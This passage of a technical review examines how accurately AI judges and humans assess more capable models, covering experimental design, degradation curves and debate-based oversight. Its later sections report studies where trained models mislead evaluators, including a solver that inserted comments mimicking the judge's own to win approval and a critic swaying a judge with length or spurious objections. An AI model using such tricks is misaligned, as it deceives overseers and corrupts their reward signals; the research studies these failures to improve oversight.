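*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) illustrates how hard the causes are to separate. The researchers planted errors in good answers to difficult requests, for example by reversing a condition in a program. A model then revised each damaged answer twice, once with feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without. The researchers kept the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, and asked a judge which revision was better.

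| Model that wrote the revisions | Cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro judging | Same model judging itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 54.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the much stronger judge, was 13 points better than Qwen3-8B at judging Qwen3-8B's revisions, but no better than Gemini 3 Flash at judging Flash's revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the contrast to the capability gap: the errors that were too hard for Qwen3-8B were still fairly easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge, while those that were too hard for Flash were also hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

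The 54% figures are not close to chance, because the judge could declare a tie and every tie counted as an error. The two rows also use different cases, and Flash's are probably harder because a strong model got them wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro shares a model family with Flash but not with Qwen3-8B, so the second row combines a narrower gap, probably harder cases and a shared family.

In a further test, Flash judged only Qwen3-8B's revisions, so the judge and the evaluated model stayed the same. Flash was right in 87.7% of the cases where it could fix the error without feedback, and in 72.2% of those where it needed feedback. The 15.5-point difference must come from differences between the cases. The second group is also part of the set on which Flash scored 54.4% when judging its own revisions. That score is nearly 18 points lower than 72.2%, which may reflect who wrote the revisions, although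 the two sets of cases overlap only in part.

#### Why more judges may not help

Experimenters often use a panel of judges to make a result more secure. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in total. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, worth about 3.5 independent ones, and higher correlations among the most accurate judges, even from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis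 had ignored shared errors.

Judges can share errors, so a degradation curve that looks the same for ten judges is weaker confirmation than ten separate experiments. Using judges from different model families does not fully solve this problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing families did not make errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge failed in the same places, but could not determine whether the cause was similar training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the labels.

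### A crossed design

To separate these causes, an experimenter can have every judge assess every evaluated model on the same tasks. Six judges and six models make 36 pairings, but each model answers each task only once. In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each evaluated model, a row shows how one judge performs on increasingly strong models, and a column shows how different judges perform on the same outputs.

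Pairs with equal gaps lie along the diagonals. If the gap alone determines accuracy, a weak judge assessing a middling model should do about as well as a middling judge assessing a strong one. If accuracy changes along a diagonal, the strength of the judge or of the evaluated model matters separately from the gap. This check is impossible with only one judge per model.

#### Balancing right and wrong answers

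Each model should contribute equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, an AICET project at the National University of Singapore, fourteen models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Balanced accuracy reveals this kind of weakness only if there are enough wrong answers to estimate the true-negative rate.

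Strong models produce wrong answers only after many attempts. One that solves a task 95% of the time will give about three wrong answers in 64 tries. These will often be slips the model rarely makes, which may be easier to catch than a mistake it makes every time. Reporting each model's usual solve rate on the selected tasks lets readers see how unusual its mistakes are.

#### Matching difficulty

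The most closely matched comparison uses a wrong answer from each model on the same task, as *Variation in Verification* does, and then repeats this with right answers. If the experimenter has to use difficulty bands instead, the difficulty scores should come from models that are neither judges nor evaluated models, because a score that includes the judge's own solve rate partly measures the gap it is supposed to control for.

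Matching limits which tasks each comparison can include. The comparison of wrong answers covers only tasks that the strongest model failed at least once, because easy tasks that it always solves provide no wrong answer to match. The comparison of right answers covers only tasks that the weakest model solved at least once. The two rates therefore describe different sets of tasks, so the write-up should include the number of tasks dropped from each comparison.

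Experimenters can hold task difficulty constant, but they should not match models on how subtle their mistakes are. A more capable model is harder to judge partly because its mistakes are subtler, so choosing only equally obvious mistakes from every model would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

#### Separating families

Each family should supply both weak and strong models, so that narrow and wide gaps occur within families and between them. Family names are only a rough guide to similarity. Kim and colleagues found that two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Measuring CAPA on a separate set of multiple-choice questions would reveal such a pair before the experiment starts.

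A more direct check is to group the evaluated model's wrong answers by whether the judge solved the task, made the same mistake or made a different one when working alone. The experimenter can then calculate the true-negative rate for each group. If judges still miss more of the stronger models' mistakes on tasks they solved themselves, shared wrong answers cannot be the reason.

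## Estimating how judge accuracy falls as the gap widens

Each pairing of a judge with an evaluated model gives one point on a degradation curve, with the capability gap on the horizontal axis and the judge's balanced accuracy on that model's outputs on the vertical axis. The true-positive and true-negative rates need separate curves because they can move in opposite directions. The slope of a line fitted through the points estimates how much accuracy the judge loses per unit of gap, but the estimate depends partly on how the experimenter widened the gap.

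### Two ways to widen the gap

In a *fixed-judge* design, one judge assesses a series of increasingly strong models, much as a developer might keep an old grader while new models come out. In a *fixed-model* design, increasingly weak judges assess the same outputs from one model. This takes less work, because the experimenter collects and labels the outputs only once.

The two designs can give different slopes over the same range of gaps, and a more general version of the formula from Chen and colleagues suggests why. Let $c$ be the share of tasks the judge can solve, and let $w$ be the share of the model's wrong answers that the judge would also have given. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, then

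$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1+c-w}{2}.$$

A weaker judge has a lower $c$. A stronger evaluated model leaves $c$ unchanged on the same tasks, so accuracy falls only if $w$ rises. Here is an invented example:

| Pairing | Judge solves | Model solves | $w$ | Gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pair | 60% | 60% | 10% | 0 points | 75% |
| Weaker judge | 40% | 60% | 15% | 20 points | 62.5% |
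| Stronger model | 60% | 80% | 15% | 20 points | 72.5% |

The same 20-point gap costs 12.5 points of accuracy in one design and 2.5 in the other.

Real judges do more than compare answers, so the difference can also be in the opposite direction. In *Variation in Verification*, strengthening the evaluated model cut one judge's true-negative rate by 51 percentage points and narrowed the difference between strong and weak judges. A fixed-model curve for a strong model could therefore be nearly flat.

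The decline can appear even when the judge is a test suite, which cannot solve anything itself. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 across ten models between a model's accuracy and its false-positive rate, which is how often the tests pass its faulty programs. The tests were the same for every model, so the differences in false-positive rate must come from the programs.

### Where the curve can flatten

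Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, but other scoring rules have different baselines. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) tested models that choose which of two candidates matches a video. When a model had to be right about both videos in a pair, guessing scored 25% and always giving the same answer scored 0%.

Near the floor, a judge has little accuracy left to lose, so its curve flattens even if the gap still matters. An experimenter can build the floor $f$ into the fitted curve:

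$$\text{accuracy} = f + \frac{1-f}{1+e^{-(a-bG)}}.$$

Here $G$ is the gap, $a$ sets the accuracy at zero gap, and $b$ sets how steeply accuracy falls. The true-negative rate can fall below 50%, and is 0% for a judge that accepts everything. Even balanced accuracy can fall below 50% if the judge shares enough of the model's mistakes ($w > c$). On research mathematics, two of Chen and colleagues' judges scored 0.31 and 0.32 on a measure where chance is 0.5.

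The rest of the curve need not be straight either. In *Variation in Verification*, balanced accuracy rose linearly with the judge's solve rate on medium problems. On hard mathematics it levelled off around 65%, and on easy problems it rose much faster once the solve rate passed about 90%.

That last threshold may partly reflect the choice of axis. Going from 90% to 99% covers the same distance in log-odds as going from 50% to 92%, so the bend could shrink or disappear on a log-odds scale.

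The shape of the curve also depends on the kind of error. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges of every size passed 78–99% of worked solutions with a necessary step deleted. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, passed 95.3%, and a much smaller model had the lowest pass rate. But the largest judge flagged 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact and only 2.0% of intact ones. A fixed-model curve would be flat for missing steps but not for invented facts.

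A line with flat ends, like the one Engels and colleagues fitted to Elo ratings, can represent both a plateau and a threshold, but five or six models are too few to estimate its four parameters precisely.

### A regression for individual verdicts

Averaging each pairing into one point discards information about the tasks. A logistic regression can use every verdict. For judge $j$, evaluated model $m$ and task $i$, let $P_{ijm}$ be the probability that the verdict is correct. Then

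$$\ln\frac{P_{ijm}}{1-P_{ijm}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G_{jm} + \beta_2 D_i + u_j + v_m + t_i.$$

$G_{jm}$ is the capability gap. $D_i$ is the task's difficulty, measured with models outside the experiment and centered so that an average task has a value of zero. The experimenter should fit the equation separately to right and wrong outputs, so that one fit describes the true-positive rate and the other the true-negative rate.

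In the fit for wrong outputs, $\beta_0$ gives the log-odds of catching a mistake on an average task when judge and model are equally capable. $\beta_1$ is the change in those log-odds for each extra unit of gap at the same difficulty, and $\beta_2$ is the change for each extra unit of difficulty at the same gap. If a typical judge catches 80% of mistakes at zero gap and $\beta_1$ is −0.5, it catches about 71% at a gap of one unit, 60% at two and 47% at three.

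The remaining terms allow for differences between individual judges, models and tasks. A positive $u_j$ means the judge does better than its gaps predict, a positive $v_m$ means the model's outputs are easier to judge than its ability predicts, and $t_i$ does the same for a task. These should be random effects, assumed to be drawn from a distribution with a mean of zero. If every judge and model had an unrestricted constant instead, those constants could account for the gap's entire effect, because the gap is the model's ability minus the judge's.

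*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of regression to compare people with language models on reasoning tasks. The regression had a random term for each participant, human or model, and one for each item, and removing either made the fit significantly worse. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) also gives each judge its own slope, in a regression of how strongly judges favour one of two answers. With enough evaluated models, adding a slope for each judge here would let estimated accuracy fall faster for some judges than for others.

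Ignoring difficulty can distort the results. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, allowing a verifier's error rates to vary between software tasks cut forecast error from 5.35 points to 2.74. Chen and colleagues found that one judge's score on factual questions fell from 0.86 to 0.74 when they compared right and wrong answers only within the same question. The higher score included credit for recognising easy questions.

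The equation assumes that widening the gap has the same effect whether the judge or the other model changes. Adding a term $\beta_3 A_j$ for the judge's ability tests this assumption. The slope is still $\beta_1$ when the judge is fixed, but it becomes $\beta_1-\beta_3$ when the other model is fixed, because lowering $A_j$ by one unit widens the gap by one unit. If $\beta_3$ is close to zero, one curve can describe both designs.

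### Why more questions are not enough

Judges can be much less accurate on one model than on another of similar ability. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges assess the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's and Qwen's accuracy differed by only five points, but the judges' balanced accuracy was 14 and 17 points lower on Gemma than on Qwen. Asking more biology questions would measure that difference more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the difference was related to capability.

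To calculate the effect on a slope, suppose one judge assesses models spread evenly over four units of gap. Its true-negative rate is around 60%, and its rate on each model typically differs from the underlying line by 8 points because of factors specific to that model.

| Evaluated models | Wrong outputs from each | 95% margin of error for the slope, in points per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | ±8.2 |
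| 5 | 10,000 | ±8.1 |
| 15 | 1,000 | ±3.7 |

Tripling the number of models more than halves the margin of error, but collecting ten times as many outputs barely reduces it. With five models, a real decline of 5 points per unit would be indistinguishable from no decline.

Crossing six judges with six models produces 36 points on the plot, but they come from only 12 roles, and one unusual judge affects six points. The uncertainty calculation has to account for this dependence. Chen and colleagues use a *bootstrap*, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data, and they resample whole questions because verdicts on the same question are related. To support a conclusion about models in general, an experimenter also has to resample the judges and evaluated models.

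### How long a trained judge lasts

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether judges trained on weaker models' answers could assess stronger models. The tasks came from MMLU-Pro and DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. On DeepScaleR, the weak models solved 17–26% of problems and the strong models 42–50%.

Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model. The judge had to pick the right one in both presentation orders, so guessing scores 25%. The weak and strong test sets used the same questions, and no judge saw its own base model's answers.

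Singh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges in three ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* taught them to imitate GPT-4o explanations that reached correct verdicts. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) taught them to prefer those explanations over ones that reached wrong verdicts. The third method combined the two.

All nine judges trained on weak models' answers to DeepScaleR did worse on the strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. On MMLU-Pro, where the study trained only the two Mistral-made models, the drops were 0.1 to 1.8 points. But the same models without judge training also dropped by 2.7 to 4.7 points on DeepScaleR. The average drop was about 3.5 points with or without training, so training on weak models' answers does not explain most of the drop.

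Training on the strong models' answers reversed the slope. Eight of the nine DeepScaleR judges trained that way did better on strong models' answers than on weak models' answers. A stronger model's answers are therefore not harder for every judge to assess, and a degradation curve for trained judges has to be reported with the source of the answers they trained on.

Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, in which a judge trained on weak answers gets further training on strong ones. They tested this only with DPO on DeepScaleR. The table shows accuracy on strong models' answers to new questions.

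| Judge | Trained on weak answers | Weak, then strong | Trained from scratch on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Judges trained from scratch were still about 4 points more accurate than continually trained ones, and continual training hardly improved two of the three judges. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that continual training largely removes the advantage of training from scratch. However, the comparison favours the judges trained from scratch, because they had three passes through the strong answers and the continually trained ones had only one.

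New questions reduced judge accuracy more than stronger models did. In all but one case, DeepScaleR judges were less accurate on questions absent from their training, by as much as 10.2 points. An experimenter who tests weak models on familiar questions and strong models on new ones could mistake the effect of new questions for degradation caused by the capability gap.

The strong models' solve rate on the mathematics problems was 22 to 25 percentage points higher than the weak models', and judge accuracy fell by about 3.5 points on average over that range. Because the study has only a weak group and a strong group, it can estimate the average slope of this decline but not whether the decline is linear or curved.

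### What a weaker judge is worth in labels

A judge that is inaccurate because the gap is wide might still be useful if a small labelled sample can correct the bias in its verdicts. Dorner and colleagues calculated how many labels this correction can save.

Code the truth and the judge's verdict as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. For randomly sampled outputs, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can multiply the effective number of true labels by more than

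$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The squared correlation, $\rho^2$, is the share of the variation in the truth that the judge's verdicts account for. Collecting more verdicts cannot raise this share. When combined with the verdicts, 100 labels can give an estimate as precise as 200 labels alone if $\rho^2$ is 0.5, or 1,000 if it is 0.9.

The earlier limit on savings follows from this formula. When the judge performs worse than the evaluated model, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5, so the effective number of labels can at most double. "Worse" has a precise meaning here. If $b$ is the evaluated model's true score and AG is how often the judge's verdicts on that model match the truth, the condition is

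$$0.5 \le \text{AG} \le b.$$

This condition doesn't include the judge's own solve rate. AG is the judge's raw accuracy, and a judge that accepts everything has an AG of exactly $b$. A judge therefore counts as worse when its verdicts are at least as accurate as a coin flip but no more accurate than accepting everything. As models improve, more judges meet this condition even if their error rates stay the same.

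For example, take a judge that always accepts 90% of right outputs and rejects 60% of wrong ones:

| Model's true score | Judge's agreement with the truth | $\rho^2$ | Most that 100 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 0.29 | 140 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.18 | 121 |
| 97% | 89% | 0.07 | 108 |

The judge agrees with the truth more often as the model improves, but its verdicts save fewer labels. In an extreme case, a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its outputs at random. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and gets the average score exactly right, but its verdicts save no labels because they are uncorrelated with the truth.

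The limit loosens gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum factor is four instead of two. The limit therefore may not hold for tasks that are much easier to check than to solve.

Dorner and colleagues checked the result on real data by calculating $\tau$ from observed correlations. On MMLU, a judge marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. $\tau$ stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, they used GPT-4's preferences in place of experts' preferences on six models. $\tau$ came close to two for some models but never exceeded it.

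Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama-3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, the factor rose slightly above two for Llama-3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

Labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure a judge's error rates on one model and use them to correct its scores for the next. The usual formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

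$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{share accepted} + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}.$$

Correcting two models' scores with error rates measured on one of them works only if the judge has the same error rates on the other. In the first section's example of two equally accurate versions of a model, the judge missed more of the newer version's mistakes, which gave that version a false lead of 8 points. Correcting both scores with the older version's error rates would increase the lead to about 11 points, because the formula divides it by 0.7 (a TPR of 0.9 plus a TNR of 0.8, minus 1).

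Fiedler derives the general result. If $\theta_A$ is model A's true score and the correction uses error rates from model B, the error in A's corrected score is

$$\frac{\theta_A(\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B)-(1-\theta_A)(\text{TNR}_A-\text{TNR}_B)}{\text{TPR}_B+\text{TNR}_B-1}.$$

The denominator is small for a poor judge, so even a modest difference between models can produce a large error.

The biology questions from MMLU-Pro are a severe case. Gemma answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 71.8%, but Mistral Large, one of the judges, accepted only 75% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points.

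| Method | Mistral Large judging | Gemma 4 31B judging |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Labelled-sample correction for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Borrowing Qwen's error rates made the comparison much worse than leaving the verdicts uncorrected, and the 95% intervals excluded the true value. Using each model's own rates in the same formula gave intervals about 100 points wide. The last row uses the kind of correction Dorner and colleagues studied, with the same total number of labels as the borrowed-rate method. Its estimate put the right model ahead but overstated the lead.

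Borrowing a correction can be unsafe even when a test finds no significant difference in error rates. On mathematics questions, the judges' overall quality did not differ significantly between the two models, whose true scores were only 0.3 points apart. The borrowed correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026) estimate the judge's error rates and the model's failure rate together, using labelled outputs from that same model, so they don't need to borrow error rates from another model. They use the labelled sample to limit the error rates to a plausible range, which cut mean squared error by up to 9% compared with similar methods. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence cut it by up to 30%. These methods make better use of labels, but each new model still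 needs some labelled outputs.

### What another group needs

A result is useful to other researchers only if they can tell how the experimenters measured each axis. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) found that rankings of judges mostly held when a different model produced the outputs, but the accuracies themselves did not. Giving the judge's name and an average accuracy is therefore not enough. A report should include:

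- the exact versions of all judges and evaluated models, with their prompts, tools and reasoning settings, and whose answers and which questions any trained judge trained on;
- both models' solve rates on the experiment's tasks, with raw counts, and their scores on a public capability index;
- the number of right and wrong outputs accepted and rejected for each pairing and difficulty level, along with the score that guessing would earn;
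- the source of the labels and their estimated error rate;
- whether the judge, the evaluated model or both changed along the curve, and the fitted equation with its coefficients;
- any correction applied to the judge's scores, and which model's outputs supplied the error rates;
- the margins of error, and whether they allow for a different choice of questions, judges and evaluated models.

If researchers publish each verdict with its task, judge, evaluated model and true label, others can refit the curve using a different measure of the gap. A group adding new models should also rerun at least one of the original pairings of judge and evaluated model on the original tasks. If the judge's accuracy differs from the original result by more than sampling error, the set-ups differ in some way that the gap does not capture, and the new points cannot yet be added to the original curve.

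## Whether the results carry over to superhuman systems

Every point on a degradation curve comes from an existing judge and an existing evaluated model, on tasks with known answers. But many people who want such a curve care about cases where people, or models they trust, have to judge systems more capable than any person.

### The case for transfer

If a judge's accuracy depends on the capability gap between it and the model it evaluates, and not on how capable either is, then a small model judging a large one can stand in for a person judging a superhuman system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues built an experiment on this analogy in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had small language models label examples, trained larger models on those labels, and compared the results with training on correct labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude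 of training compute. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two models. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to judging.

The assumption that only the gap matters is probably wrong in its simplest form. In *Variation in Verification*, the strength of the evaluated model seemed to have an effect separate from the gap. But an experimenter can measure that effect by having every judge assess every model, and then account for it in the fitted curve.

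Trends can also be tested as new models come out. Several generations of models have overtaken a judge from two years ago, and each provides a wider capability gap to test it on. In practice, judges may only have to handle a small gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that developers may have each generation of models judge the next, in which case experiments with neighbouring models would be a fair analogy. However, errors could build up from one generation to the next.

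Finally, nobody has better evidence in advance than judge experiments. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar oversight protocol in production. This lack of evidence from real use is a good reason to run judge experiments, but it doesn't make their results more likely to carry over to superhuman systems.

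### Tasks with known answers

An experimenter can count a judge's errors only on tasks with known answers, which may also be the tasks whose answers are easiest to check. If so, curves from mathematics and programming understate how quickly accuracy falls on research plans or policy advice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges this limitation of its own mathematics problems. On subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. Carro and colleagues faced the same limitation when choosing debate topics. They used scientific and technological developments because the subjects on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as politics, often have no agreed answer.

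The best reply is that a task can be easy to label and still hard to judge. Researchers can label an answer to an ARC puzzle at once by comparing it with a hidden grid, but the judge never sees the grid. They can label a forecast once the outcome is known, but the judge has to assess it before the event. Some experiments also make judging harder than real oversight would be. In the mathematics experiment, the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. A judge that spotted a flaw might therefore have to solve the whole problem itself, whereas a real reviewer could often just send the work back.

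This reply doesn't cover tasks that will never be labeled. Experimenters can get some idea of how much that matters by sorting tasks by how much effort it took to label them. If accuracy falls equally fast on answers that experts confirmed in a minute and on answers that took them a week, it is more reasonable to extend the curve to answers that nobody has confirmed. If accuracy falls faster on the answers that took longer, the published curves are probably too optimistic about the unconfirmed ones.

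### Curves extended past their data

Two fitted curves can nearly match across the range of the data but give very different predictions beyond it. In an invented example, a judge catches 80% of mistakes when there is no capability gap. As the gap grows, one fitted curve falls towards zero and the other levels off at 50%.

| Gap (log-odds) | Curve that can fall to 0% | Curve that levels off at 50% |
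|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 71% | 69% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 35% | 52% |
| 6 | 17% | 50% |

Results from an experiment that stopped at a gap of 2 could not distinguish these curves. At a gap of 6, the evaluated model fools the judge five times out of six under the first curve, while under the second the judge is guessing. The 400-point figures from Engels and colleagues depend on a similar choice of curve, since their models spanned only 274 points.

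Thresholds cause a similar problem. Elasky and colleagues now describe their results as showing that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above some level of capability. Experiments with judges above that level would not show what happens below it. If the threshold depends on the judge's own ability, people who are above it will stay above it as models improve. If it depends on the gap between judge and model, they will eventually fall below it. A few pairings of judge and model are not enough to determine which kind of threshold it is.

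Developers can avoid the longest extrapolations by forecasting one generation ahead and refitting the curve when the new models arrive. When two curves fit equally well, the cautious choice is to plan for the lower one.

### Models trained to satisfy the judge

Most judge experiments use an evaluated model that has never been trained against the judge. But developers do train models on judges' verdicts, and a model rewarded for approval can learn to win approval without being right.

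#### People misled after training

The best-known human evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards a model for answers that people would rate highly. Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The reward came from a model of people's judgments or, for programs, from the two easiest test cases, rather than from live human ratings. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to evaluate outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code.

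| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, so the gap in solve rates barely changed, but the human evaluators' true-negative rate fell by 18 to 24 points. A degradation curve would show this as a nearly vertical drop, which no measure of capability could have predicted. The trained models' wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

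But the training set-up had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task never received the passage. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate left out the information needed for 86–88% of the questions. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

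Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes as the source of the reward. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

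They tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. People did accept more wrong answers from those trained models, but it is now unclear whether ordinary training produces such models. The fault may also be less artificial for superhuman systems than it was in 2024, because people worry that those systems will be rewarded by a judge that cannot establish the truth. The analogy is imperfect, since a superhuman model would usually have the information it needs to be right.

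#### Training against a weaker model

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a cleaner test with a model as judge. A model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve competition mathematics, with rewards based on the verdicts of a fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

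The experiment measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation $\rho$ between verdicts and truth from the previous section. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. When the judge worked alone, the coefficient fell steadily while the reward kept rising. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. One of the solver's tricks was to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, which it did in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

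The coefficient also changes with how often the solver is right, but not by enough to explain the decline. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones would score 0.53 on a solver that is right 65% of the time and 0.52 on one that is right 73% of the time.

With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not collapse. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy difference between training on the lone judge's rewards and training on the key. The solver trained with debate was at least as capable as the one trained without it, so the widening capability gap cannot be the only reason the lone judge declined. To separate the effect of the gap from the effect of training against the judge, an experimenter could have the same judge, without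 a critic, grade an equally accurate solver trained on the answer key. That training would not have rewarded the solver for tricks that work on the judge.

Debate did not protect the judge automatically. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, and the researchers expect this kind of exploitation by default. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but also kept critics from explaining subtle errors. Adding a critic that had not trained alongside the solver did not improve on the judge alone.

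The same paper discusses a concurrent experiment with a less reassuring outcome. The solver, Qwen3-30B, became more accurate on an easier set of mathematics problems, but the critic learned to sway a weaker judge with spurious objections. The solver already did well on those problems before training, which may explain part of the difference. In both experiments, the solver could improve while the critic was exploiting the judge or trying to, so a rise in the solver's accuracy does not prove that the judge is still reliable.

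Experimenters can address the objection by saving copies of a model at intervals during training, measuring the judge's accuracy on each copy, and plotting it against both the amount of training and the capability gap. A curve drawn only from models that never trained against the judge should carry a warning that says so.

### People and models as judges

Nearly all the points on existing curves come from model judges, while the worry about superhuman systems is usually that they will outmatch human judges. Carro and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of the two kinds of judge. They wrote true and false statements about 100 subtopics within ten developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three turns each. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

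The study collected 507 judgments from people recruited online, across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy made no significant difference to accuracy (51.3% to 48.8%). Judges who read a debate on one subtopic and answered about a related one were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than guessing.

Model judges gave mixed results. Carro and colleagues tested them with and without instructions to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. The instructions brought the models' starting accuracy close to that of people.

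| Judge | No assigned belief, before and after debate | Assigned belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3%, 57.6% | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8%, 90.4% | 51.5%, 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9%, 96.0% | 52.5%, 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8%, 91.3% | 50.3%, 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4%, 84.8% | 53.8%, 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3%, 78.9% | 52.3%, 50.8% |

Among these models, the changes are statistically significant only for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. Debate did not significantly help any of the three small open models, and it cut the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

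#### How wide the gap was

Carro and colleagues justify their capability gap by noting that the human judges were not experts in the topics, that the debater outranked the model judges on public leaderboards, and that each judge's accuracy before the debate showed how much the judge already knew. They did not measure the debater's accuracy on the same statements, arguing that its role depends on persuasion as well as knowledge. The study therefore measures only the judges' side of the solve-rate gap.

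The missing figure matters most for the stronger model judges. Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time before reading the debate, so it could gain only about seven points, while people could gain nearly 59. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the gap was narrow for these models and that this may explain some of the mixed results. The judges with assigned beliefs had more room to improve, but they were instructed both to answer from those beliefs and to abandon them if the arguments were strong enough. Their verdicts may reflect how they balanced those two instructions rather than how persuasive they found the debate.

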